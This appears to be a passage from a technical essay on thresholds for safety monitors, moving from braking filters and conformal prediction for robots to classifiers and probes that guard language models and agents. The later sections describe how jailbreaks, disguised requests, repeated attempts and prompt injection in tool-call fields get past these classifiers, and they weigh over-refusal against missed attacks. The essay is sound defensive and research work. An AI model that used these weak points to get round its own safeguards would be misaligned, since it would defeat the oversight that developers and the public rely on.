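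A control barrier function intervenes more gradually. The engineer chooses a function b that is positive in safe states, and the filter limits how fast b may fall:

rate of change of b ≥ −κb,

where κ is a positive constant. As b approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero too, so b never becomes negative. Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the main controller wanted.

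For the car, ignoring the delay, b can be d − v²/(2a). With κ = 0.5 per second, a speed of 20 m/s and available braking of 6 m/s², the filter's limits are:

| Distance to obstacle | What the filter allows |
|---|---|
| 100 m | acceleration of up to 4 m/s² |
| 73 m | no acceleration |
| 60 m | braking of at least 2 m/s² |
| 33 m | full braking, 6 m/s² |

In rain, the condition at 33 m requires more braking than the car can produce. *Physical AI* points out that a filter therefore needs corrective actions the system can carry out, and a fallback for when the calculation finds no such action.

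In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) let the system leave the backup's region if the main controller can show a way back. At each step, the controller proposes a series of commands, and the monitor simulates them. If they lead safely back to the region, the system carries out the first command and stores the rest. If a later proposal fails this check, the system follows the stored commands back, and the backup takes over.

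The basic proof works because the system always has a tested way to return to a safe state. The proof assumes an exact model, although Abate and colleagues extend the design to bounded disturbances. If the model assumes dry brakes, the stored commands will also fail in the rain.

### Predicting the probability of staying safe

Reachability analysis accounts for the worst disturbance, however unlikely. A monitor can instead estimate the probability that the system will stay safe, and intervene when that probability falls below a threshold.

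Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, do most of the computation before deployment. They divide the possible states into small boxes, and their model allows a move from one box to another if any state in the first can reach any state in the second. They add the perception errors they recorded in simulation. For each box and command, they then calculate the lowest probability of staying safe over a set number of steps and store it in a table. During operation, the monitor only has to look up this probability.

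The monitor can look up the chance of staying safe for one best estimate of the state, or average the chances over several possible states. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an obstacle is 60 m away, where the table gives a 99.9% chance of staying safe, and a 10% chance that it is 40 m away, where the table gives 50%. The average is about 95%. If the monitor looked up only the mean distance of 58 m, it might get a figure close to 99.9% and miss most of the risk.

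Cleaveland and colleagues call a safety estimate conservative if, for example, cases given a 99% chance of staying safe do so at least 99% of the time. They prove that their monitor's estimates are conservative if the model is conservative and the state estimates are calibrated. The monitor's estimates were also conservative in simulations of water tanks. But perception errors in fog could be larger than the recorded ones, which would make the monitor overconfident.

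*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) instead learns the model from records of the system's behaviour. It describes each state by yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen, and counts how often one state follows another. In the paper's example, the stove went on in 31 of 184 steps from one state, so the estimated probability is 17%. The method adds a small constant to the count of every physically possible transition, because an event missing from the records may still happen.

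In driving simulations, PROBGUARD warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead at a threshold that raised no false alarms, and up to 38.7 seconds ahead at stricter thresholds. These are the longest warnings, so typical ones may be much shorter. In household robots run by language models, asking the model to reconsider its plan cut unsafe behaviour by 65%, but the robots completed only 80% as many tasks. Unsafe behaviour per completed task therefore fell by about 57%. Halting the robot cut unsafe behaviour by 94% but reduced the number of completed tasks even more.

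A threshold on the probability of becoming unsafe means little without a time span. If the risk is 0.1% per step, the chance of staying safe is 99% over 10 steps but only 37% over 1,000.

Uncertainty can also be the signal when nobody has a model of the dangers. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) ran slightly altered copies of a robot's model and measured how much their proposed movements differed. They set the threshold on 50 successful runs under familiar conditions, then moved the objects. The AUROC for detecting failures was 0.96 on tasks about spatial relations but only 0.64 on tasks about handling objects. A backup that relied on this signal would have worked much less well on the handling tasks, even though both tests changed the objects' positions.

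### Calibrated margins around moving obstacles

A pedestrian's future position is harder to bound than a car's braking distance. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022), a neural network predicts where each pedestrian will be at each future step, and the planner keeps the robot outside a circle around each predicted position. Past prediction errors determine the radius of each circle.

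To keep the chance that any error falls outside its circle over 20 steps below 5%, the method allows a 0.25% chance at each step. With 2,000 calibration recordings, the radius for each step is the fifth-largest error at that step. The circles are larger for steps further in the future, so the planner recalculates the path after every step. If the planner always finds a path, the proof requires only that the errors for the next step stay inside their circles each time.

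In one simulation with three pedestrians, all positions stayed inside their circles in 498 of 500 test recordings (99.6%). This is well above the guaranteed 95% because errors at neighbouring steps often occur together, and dividing the 5% between the steps does not account for that.

In a second simulation, a car crossed a junction with four pedestrians 100 times and came too close once. With 100 runs, the true rate could be as high as 4.7% at 95% confidence. The formal guarantee also doesn't quite cover this test. For each number of steps ahead, Lindemann and colleagues used the smallest radius found at any time, and they let the planner violate the margin slightly when it could not otherwise find a path. Each run had 60 planning steps, but the researchers had only enough data to calibrate for 30.

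*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) adjusts the margin during the run. It applies the update from adaptive conformal inference separately for each prediction horizon. The planner widens the circle around a predicted position after a prediction error exceeds the circle's radius and slowly narrows it otherwise, so it needs no calibration recordings.

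They tested the method on a simulated drone that had to dodge a frisbee, with 1,000 throws per setting. The alternatives estimated the uncertainty by resampling past errors or by assuming that it followed a bell curve. With an allowed failure rate of 2.5%, the results were:

| Method | Planner found a path | Avoided the frisbee when it found one | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive margin | 83.8% | 99.2% | 2.9 |
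| Resampling | 87.4% | 100% | 14.2 |
| Bell curve | 97.1% | 100% | 5.3 |

Dixit and colleagues emphasise that their drone passed closer to the frisbee and so wasted less space. But multiplying the first two columns gives 83% for the adaptive margin and 97% for the bell curve, which makes the simpler method look better. The adaptive planner failed to find a path when the circles suddenly grew, which happens if the step size is too large. Dixit and colleagues suggest adding a backup controller for those moments.

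The long-run guarantee is weak over a single throw. For a 3-second flight with 60 decisions, a 5% limit and a step size of 0.005, it would still allow an average failure rate 18 percentage points above the limit.

### When the controller changes its own data

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot does not affect how pedestrians move, which they consider roughly true of a cautious robot. But suppose engineers record pedestrians around a robot that keeps 3 m away, find the predictions good, and shrink the margin. The robot now passes closer, people step aside, and the predictions get worse. The engineers' decision caused this shift, as in performative prediction.

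Dixit and colleagues' updates can react to this after errors occur. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, try to allow for it in advance. They bound how much the errors can grow per unit change in the margin, and add that growth to the new margin.

For example, suppose missions with a margin of 1.0 m show that 0.6 m would have been enough. If a change of one metre can increase the errors by at most 0.5 m, the new margin r has to satisfy

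r ≥ 0.6 + 0.5 × (1.0 − r),

so it can fall only to 0.73 m. The engineers then run missions with that margin and repeat the calculation. If the old margin was 0.5 m and therefore too small, the condition becomes r ≥ 0.6 + 0.5 × (r − 0.5), and the new margin is 0.70 m. If a metre of change could increase the errors by a metre or more, no larger margin would satisfy the condition. The method then returns to a conservative starting margin, which the engineers have to know is safe.

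Robots that work together make correlated errors, so Cherenson and Panagou count one result per mission for each type of robot. If at least four of five robots must stay within the margin, the result is the fourth-smallest of the five errors. A 10% limit with 95% confidence then requires at least 29 missions, however many robots take part. The growth bound is harder to obtain because it has to cover every way one robot's movements affect the others, and the guarantee fails if the bound is too low.

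*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits the change in behaviour itself. A policy gives the probability of each action in a given situation. The operator has a safe policy with a record of outcomes and an untested new policy that may give better results. Nobody knows what outcomes the new policy will produce, but the operator can calculate exactly how much more often it would choose each action than the safe policy would.

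The method caps this increase. It gives each action a weight of

min(new probability, β × safe probability),

and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. A small β reproduces the safe policy and a very large one the new policy. In an invented example with three actions:

| | Failure rate of action | Safe policy | New policy | Capped, β = 2 | Capped, β = 6.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
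| Action A | 0% | 90% | 10% | 33% | 18% |
| Action B | 2% | 9% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Action C | 30% | 1% | 50% | 7% | 12% |
| Overall failure rate | – | 0.5% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 5.0% |

With a 5% limit, the best value of β would be 6.8. But the operator does not know the failure rates, so the method estimates the overall rate from the safe policy's record. It weights each recorded case by how much more often the capped policy would choose that action than the safe policy does, as in the correction for covariate shift. It also adds one imaginary failure with the largest possible weight. The method starts with a small β, tries larger values, and keeps the last one before the estimate first exceeds the limit.

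With 1,000 recorded cases that match the table's averages, it would choose a β of about 4.9. Action C, the most dangerous action, would have the least evidence, with only about ten of those cases.

Prinster and colleagues prove that for a limit α below 50% and losses between 0 and 1, the expected failure rate is at most α + (1 − α)ε, where ε is the relative change in β when one calibration case is replaced by another. If α is 5% and ε is 2%, the bound is 6.9%. The proof assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute in practice, so the experiments use approximations.

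In one experiment, a program chose which data to collect next from three datasets, and the method kept the share of forbidden choices at its 20% limit. In another, a language model proposed sequences in a test that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without a limit, more than 80% of its proposals were soon unusable. Limiting the unusable share to somewhat above 60% gave slightly better final results than no limit, because the model wasted fewer attempts. A limit that loose would be useless for a car, and none of the experiments controlled a moving machine.

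The guarantee also assumes that the mix of situations stays stable. A car that follows others more closely gets into new situations that depend on all its earlier actions. One could treat a whole drive as a single action, but the probability ratios then multiply. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely to choose each of 100 actions in a drive, it is almost 14,000 times as likely to produce that drive.

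### Needless braking and missed obstacles

Phantom braking, when a car brakes hard for no reason, can cause an accident. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 15 m apart, and the front car's emergency system brakes at 6 m/s² for an obstacle that isn't there. If the driver behind reacts after one second and brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first at a relative speed of 6 m/s. If the front car brakes at only 3 m/s² and the driver behind still brakes at 6 m/s², the gap never falls below 12 m. Gentle early braking, as with a control barrier function, therefore makes a false alarm much less dangerous.

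False alarms have to be extremely rare. A monitor that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a false positive rate of one in a million would cause a needless stop about every 28 hours. Requiring three alarms in a row would help less than it seems, because the same shadow or reflection may appear in all three images. It would also delay braking by 0.2 seconds, or 4 m at 20 m/s.

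The 2024 version of the US rule on automatic emergency braking, published by the road safety agency NHTSA, includes two tests for needless braking. The car drives over a steel plate in the road in one test and between two parked cars in the other, and the system may not add more than 0.25 g of braking in either. These tests can expose a system that regularly brakes for such objects, but they can't show that needless braking is rare. Even 299 passes over the plate without a false alarm would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 1% of such passes cause one.

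Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car cannot have all three of the properties it needs:

- it should be verifiable, meaning simple enough for engineers to prove that it works;
- it should be tolerant, meaning that it intervenes only when necessary;
- it should be sensitive, meaning that it prevents accidents across a wide range of normal conditions.

Their example is a monitor that brakes when enough laser (LiDAR) readings come from nearby objects. If the threshold is 10% of the readings, the monitor can miss a motorcycle that produces only 8% of them. A 1% threshold would detect the motorcycle, but the monitor might also brake for falling snow. (The 2021 text contrasts 10% with 90%, but a 90% threshold would make the monitor brake less often.) Software that distinguishes snow from motorcycles could solve this, but it would be too complex to verify.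 The argument is about present-day perception and is not a mathematical proof, but it fits the pattern in earlier sections, where moving a threshold could not make up for a weak score.

Jackson and colleagues describe how this conflict affects existing systems. Radar-based emergency braking may brake too late to prevent a collision, so it isn't sensitive. Monitors that use the car's full perception system can be both sensitive and tolerant but are unlikely to be verifiable.

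Their solution is to make the main controller prove that its next action is safe. The controller selects readings from laser pulses that passed between the snowflakes and reached far down the road, and sends them to the monitor with the sensor's digital signatures. The monitor checks only that the signatures are valid and that the readings lie close enough together to leave no room for an obstacle. These checks are simple, even though finding suitable readings may take complicated software. In very heavy snow there may be too few such readings, and the car would then have to stop even on an empty road.

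This proof covers what lies ahead on the road but not changes in how well the car brakes. If the readings show that the next 50 m are clear, a car travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road can safely continue for a moment. In the rain it needs 77 m to stop, and it may not detect how slippery the road is until it brakes.

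## Thresholds for classifiers that guard language models

Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer anyway. Many companies therefore add a separate classifier that gives each conversation a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can block the request, cut off the answer, or route the conversation to a weaker model or a more careful check.

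An input classifier reads the prompt, and an output classifier reads the answer. An exchange classifier reads both together, because some answers look harmless without the question. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The model computes these anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation.

Users see an answer while the model is still writing it, so an output classifier must score the answer after every token (a word or part of a word). It stops the answer as soon as one score exceeds the threshold, so the outcome depends on the highest score. A long harmless answer therefore has more chances to cross the threshold than a short one. For that reason, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) train the output classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* partly on the highest score so far.

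### Why the limit is usually on false positives

Most limits in earlier sections were on misses. Companies that guard chatbots usually set a fixed false positive rate on ordinary conversations instead, then catch as many attacks as they can. Ordinary conversations are plentiful and almost all harmless, so a company can measure this rate precisely. Attacks are rare, often go unnoticed and change in response to the defence, so companies have no representative sample for measuring misses.

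The limit on the false positive rate also has to be very low. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, of which ten are serious attacks. A false positive rate of 5% would block about 50,000 harmless conversations a day, and a rate of 0.1% would block about 1,000. Even at 0.1%, at most 1% of the blocked conversations would be attacks.

Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tried many combinations of thresholds for an input and an output classifier. They chose the one that caught the most attempts in a collection of jailbreaks while meeting three limits on false positives:

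- an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT;
- a rate of at most 5% on single questions from WildChat;
- an increase of at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a benchmark for needless refusals.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used a weighted sum instead of a limit, choosing the threshold that minimised 50 times the false positive rate on ordinary traffic plus 5 times the miss rate. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, one miss adds as much to this sum as about 1,000 false positives. Although the false positive rate has ten times the weight, each false positive barely changes that rate because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks.

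### From 44% of traffic to 0.05%

Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic conversations generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. The first prototype heavily favored safety over convenience and refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. None got the system to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model.

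A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It blocked 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. Part of the improvement came from adding permitted topics to the constitution, which taught the classifiers to distinguish harmless chemistry from harmful chemistry.

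Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared several newer designs. In most comparisons they set the thresholds so that each classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, which makes the differences in safety easier to interpret. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got at least half of an unguarded model's detail on more than five of eight questions:

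| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is much clearer than the gain in safety. If the last system were as vulnerable as the first, attackers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would have about a 12% chance of finding at most one. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests.

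In the third system, a small classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a classifier roughly three times its size. This takes about 43% of the computation needed to run the larger classifier on everything (a third for the small classifier plus a tenth for the larger one). False positives at the first stage use extra computing time but don't cause refusals, so Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. They set the second threshold using ordinary traffic, because that stage determines which users are refused.

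The last system replaces the small classifier with a probe, which passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For those conversations, the system combines the scores from the probe and the larger classifier. This is more accurate than combining two classifiers of the same kind, because the probe and the larger classifier share fewer errors. Shared errors were the main weakness of the cascades in the earlier section.

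### From short prompts to long ones

Users now paste whole books or software projects into a prompt, which makes length a common source of distribution shift. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They set the thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on prompts that contained large amounts of computer code, often close to a million tokens:

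| How the probe combines its token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest single token | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

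Averaging token scores can hide a harmful request in a long prompt. If 200 tokens of a harmful request each score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.2 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but about 0.0002 in one of 900,000. Taking the maximum score instead makes false positives more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would cause a false positive 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. One variant of the probe that uses the highest token score flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

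Averaging over short windows largely avoids both problems. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. An operator could also set a separate threshold for long prompts, since the system can measure a prompt's length before classifying it. This might help the highest-token probe but could do little for the plain average, because the harmful request barely affects the score.

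The probe can also be combined with a language model. The system accepts prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to the language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or the language model alone, although these estimates are highly uncertain.

### From curated prompts to real users

A false positive limit holds only for traffic similar to the calibration data. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five jailbreak detectors on four openly available language models. Four of the detectors read the model's internal signals, and one measures how unusual the text is. For each pair of detector and model, the researchers set a threshold that gave a 5% false positive rate on 200 curated instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from real users.

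One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these prompts, depending on the language model. In a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5%. Chance can affect results from a sample of 200, but most of the rates were too high for chance to explain. Thresholds set on equally small samples of real prompts also produced fewer false positives.

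Recalibrating MTK on real prompts lowered its false positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but made it miss more attacks. On Llama-2, the average share of attacks it caught across twelve families of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, because much of its apparent protection had come from a threshold that flagged too many users.

Some attack families went almost entirely undetected. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.92 for one family but caught only 0.2% of its prompts. For the same family on Llama-2, raising the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased the share caught from 11% to 100%. Attacks in a family often share much of their text, which may be why their scores can cluster just below a threshold. An operator who looked only at the average over families would not notice how much a small change in the threshold can affect detection.

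Tehabsim and colleagues then added examples of the missed family to MTK's reference data. On Llama-3, MTK caught all of that family, but its average detection rate for the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, another model, the average for the other families fell from 47% to under 10%, and MTK also caught less of the added family. Fixing detection of one family therefore requires testing all the others again.

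Anthropic had better results after calibrating its classifiers on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations. Their refusal rates on Anthropic's own traffic stayed below the intended 0.1%. This supports calibrating on real traffic, although Anthropic's classifiers also differ from these detectors in many other ways.

### Detecting a shift in a safety classifier's scores

Companies rarely learn outcomes soon enough to notice that a safety classifier has become less accurate. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitored the classifier's scores instead. The monitor compares the last 100 or 200 scores with an equal number of reference scores and raises an alarm when the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is too wide.

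In 86.8% of 800 simulated runs, which covered four classifiers and five kinds of change, the monitor detected the change and raised no false alarm on the matching unchanged data. Detection took about 40 prompts on average with the shorter window. The test was easy because the data switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. A working classifier should give harmful prompts higher scores, so an alarm may mean that the classifier is working correctly. The results show how quickly the monitor detects a change in scores, but not whether it detects a loss of accuracy.

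The monitor's own threshold also depended on its calibration data. More varied traffic caused 5.4 times as many false alarms until Leong recalibrated the threshold on that traffic.

After an alarm, the system tried to correct the classifier for covariate shift using estimated weights. For three of the four safety classifiers, the model that estimated the weights separated old inputs from new ones perfectly, so every old case received the smallest permitted weight and the weights gave the correction no useful information. Reducing each input to 32 numbers improved the results on one kind of change. But this was not covariate shift, because all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful. Even perfect weights could not have made up for the lack of harmful cases in the calibration data.

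Leong also found a simpler failure in language models that reason before they give a score. With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models ran out and returned no valid score in any of 100 tests. If the software replaces a missing score with a low default, every request passes, so a missing score should count as a flag.

### Why attackers are different

Like the spammer in the first section, an attacker looks for dangerous prompts that score below the threshold. A guarantee about the average miss rate doesn't cover such prompts, because they are not exchangeable with the calibration cases.

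If a classifier misses 1% of a varied set of attack prompts, someone who can try 100 independent prompts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If that prompt keeps working, the attacker can reuse it, and the miss rate for those requests is 100%. Adding a margin to the threshold for small shifts in the distribution would not help, because sending one prompt repeatedly produces a distribution almost completely different from the calibration data.

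Limiting attempts can do more than lowering the threshold a little. With ten attempts instead of 100, the attacker's chance of getting past the classifier at least once falls from 63% to about 10%. Halving the miss rate would still leave a 39% chance with 100 attempts. But a limit on attempts works only if the attacker can't easily open new accounts.

Harmless users don't try to get flagged, so the limit on false positives can still hold when attackers adapt. The company can therefore make a credible promise about false positives, but its evidence about misses comes mainly from people who try to break the system.

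That evidence depends on who attacks the system. If future attackers were exchangeable with the 183 participants who failed against Anthropic's prototype, the company could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.6% of them would succeed with similar effort. Attackers with more time or better tools may do much better. No participant in the reward programme found one jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every test question from the third system in the table of Anthropic's designs. But Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks.

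Kramár and colleagues found a similar difference. Their selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks but 42% of attacks that another language model had rewritten as disguised requests. They acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

A classifier can still make attacks less useful when attackers evade it. Cunningham and colleagues found that two methods of evading older classifiers made a model's answers worse. Its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one method and to 49% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers may find methods that reduce quality less.

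### Limits for agents that take actions

A language model that acts as an agent sends commands, called tool calls, to other software. A call to send money has separate fields for the account and the amount. If the agent reads a web page or an email that contains hidden instructions, they may cause it to change the account.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* sets a separate threshold for each role a field can play, such as the target of an action, a password or ordinary content. A field's risk score is higher when it resembles untrusted text more than it resembles the user's request. Target fields made up about 12% of the fields in the paper's tests, so a 1% limit on failures across all fields could allow about 8% of targets to fail. In one benchmark with a 10% overall limit, only 2.9% of fields failed, but these included every attacked target field.

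The same paper describes CORA (2026), which applies conformal risk control to agents that operate phone apps. CORA limits the risk of each action as a whole, so it does not separately protect the most dangerous field within an action.

Separate thresholds also worked better under new attacks and with other models. Without recalibration, they kept target failures below 2% in all eight new conditions, while a single threshold from conformal risk control did so in 57.5% of tests. Separate thresholds chosen without conformal methods did equally well, so the improvement here came from separating the thresholds. After recalibration on new data, the conformal version met the limit in 97.5% of tests and the non-conformal version in 89.4%.

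Some roles are too rare to calibrate on their own. The datasets contained at most 22 password fields for calibration, but a 1% limit requires at least 99. The method therefore pools passwords with other high-risk fields, and the guarantee covers only the pooled group as a whole.

The protection made the agents much less useful. They completed 35% of tasks without it, 25% when the system replaced flagged values with trusted ones, and 10% when it rejected flagged calls. The system intervened in 31% of harmless fields, largely because the score was weak (AUROC 0.71). These figures come from recorded runs, so an agent that could make a new plan after a rejection might complete more tasks. The limits also don't cover an agent that chooses the wrong tool or leaves out a necessary action.

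### Who bears the false positives

As with misses, a low average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group, such as chemists. Sharma and colleagues found that their later classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test. They blocked 3.4% of everyday chemistry questions from WildChat, in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors while catching the same share of attacks, so the errors are partly due to small classifiers' limited ability to interpret advanced chemistry.

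Security specialists face the same problem because they need to ask many of the same questions as attackers. The probe Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 6.7% of short harmless questions about security, compared with 0.7% of other short harmless prompts. The data they used to choose its threshold contained no harmless security questions. They consider occasional false positives on such questions acceptable, and these errors count one twenty-fifth as much as errors on ordinary traffic in their overall score.

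The argument for a strict threshold is that answering a dangerous request can do far more harm than refusing a harmless one. A chemist who is refused loses time and can look elsewhere, whereas a successful attacker might get help with a weapon that kills many people. If one miss is as bad as a million needless refusals, refusing a request minimizes expected harm even when the request has only a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous.

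I find this argument convincing for the most dangerous topics, but it doesn't justify refusals that a better classifier could avoid. When Anthropic retrained its prototype with improved methods, refusals fell from 44% of traffic to 1.74%, and fewer of the attacks recorded in the earlier test succeeded. Those attackers had not targeted the new version, so its real advantage may be smaller. Still, most of the prototype's refusals apparently happened because the classifier was weak, and lowering its threshold further would have blocked more harmless requests.

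A company could also set a higher threshold for verified chemists and security specialists. That would reduce false positives where they are most common, but it would make a verified account more valuable to an attacker.
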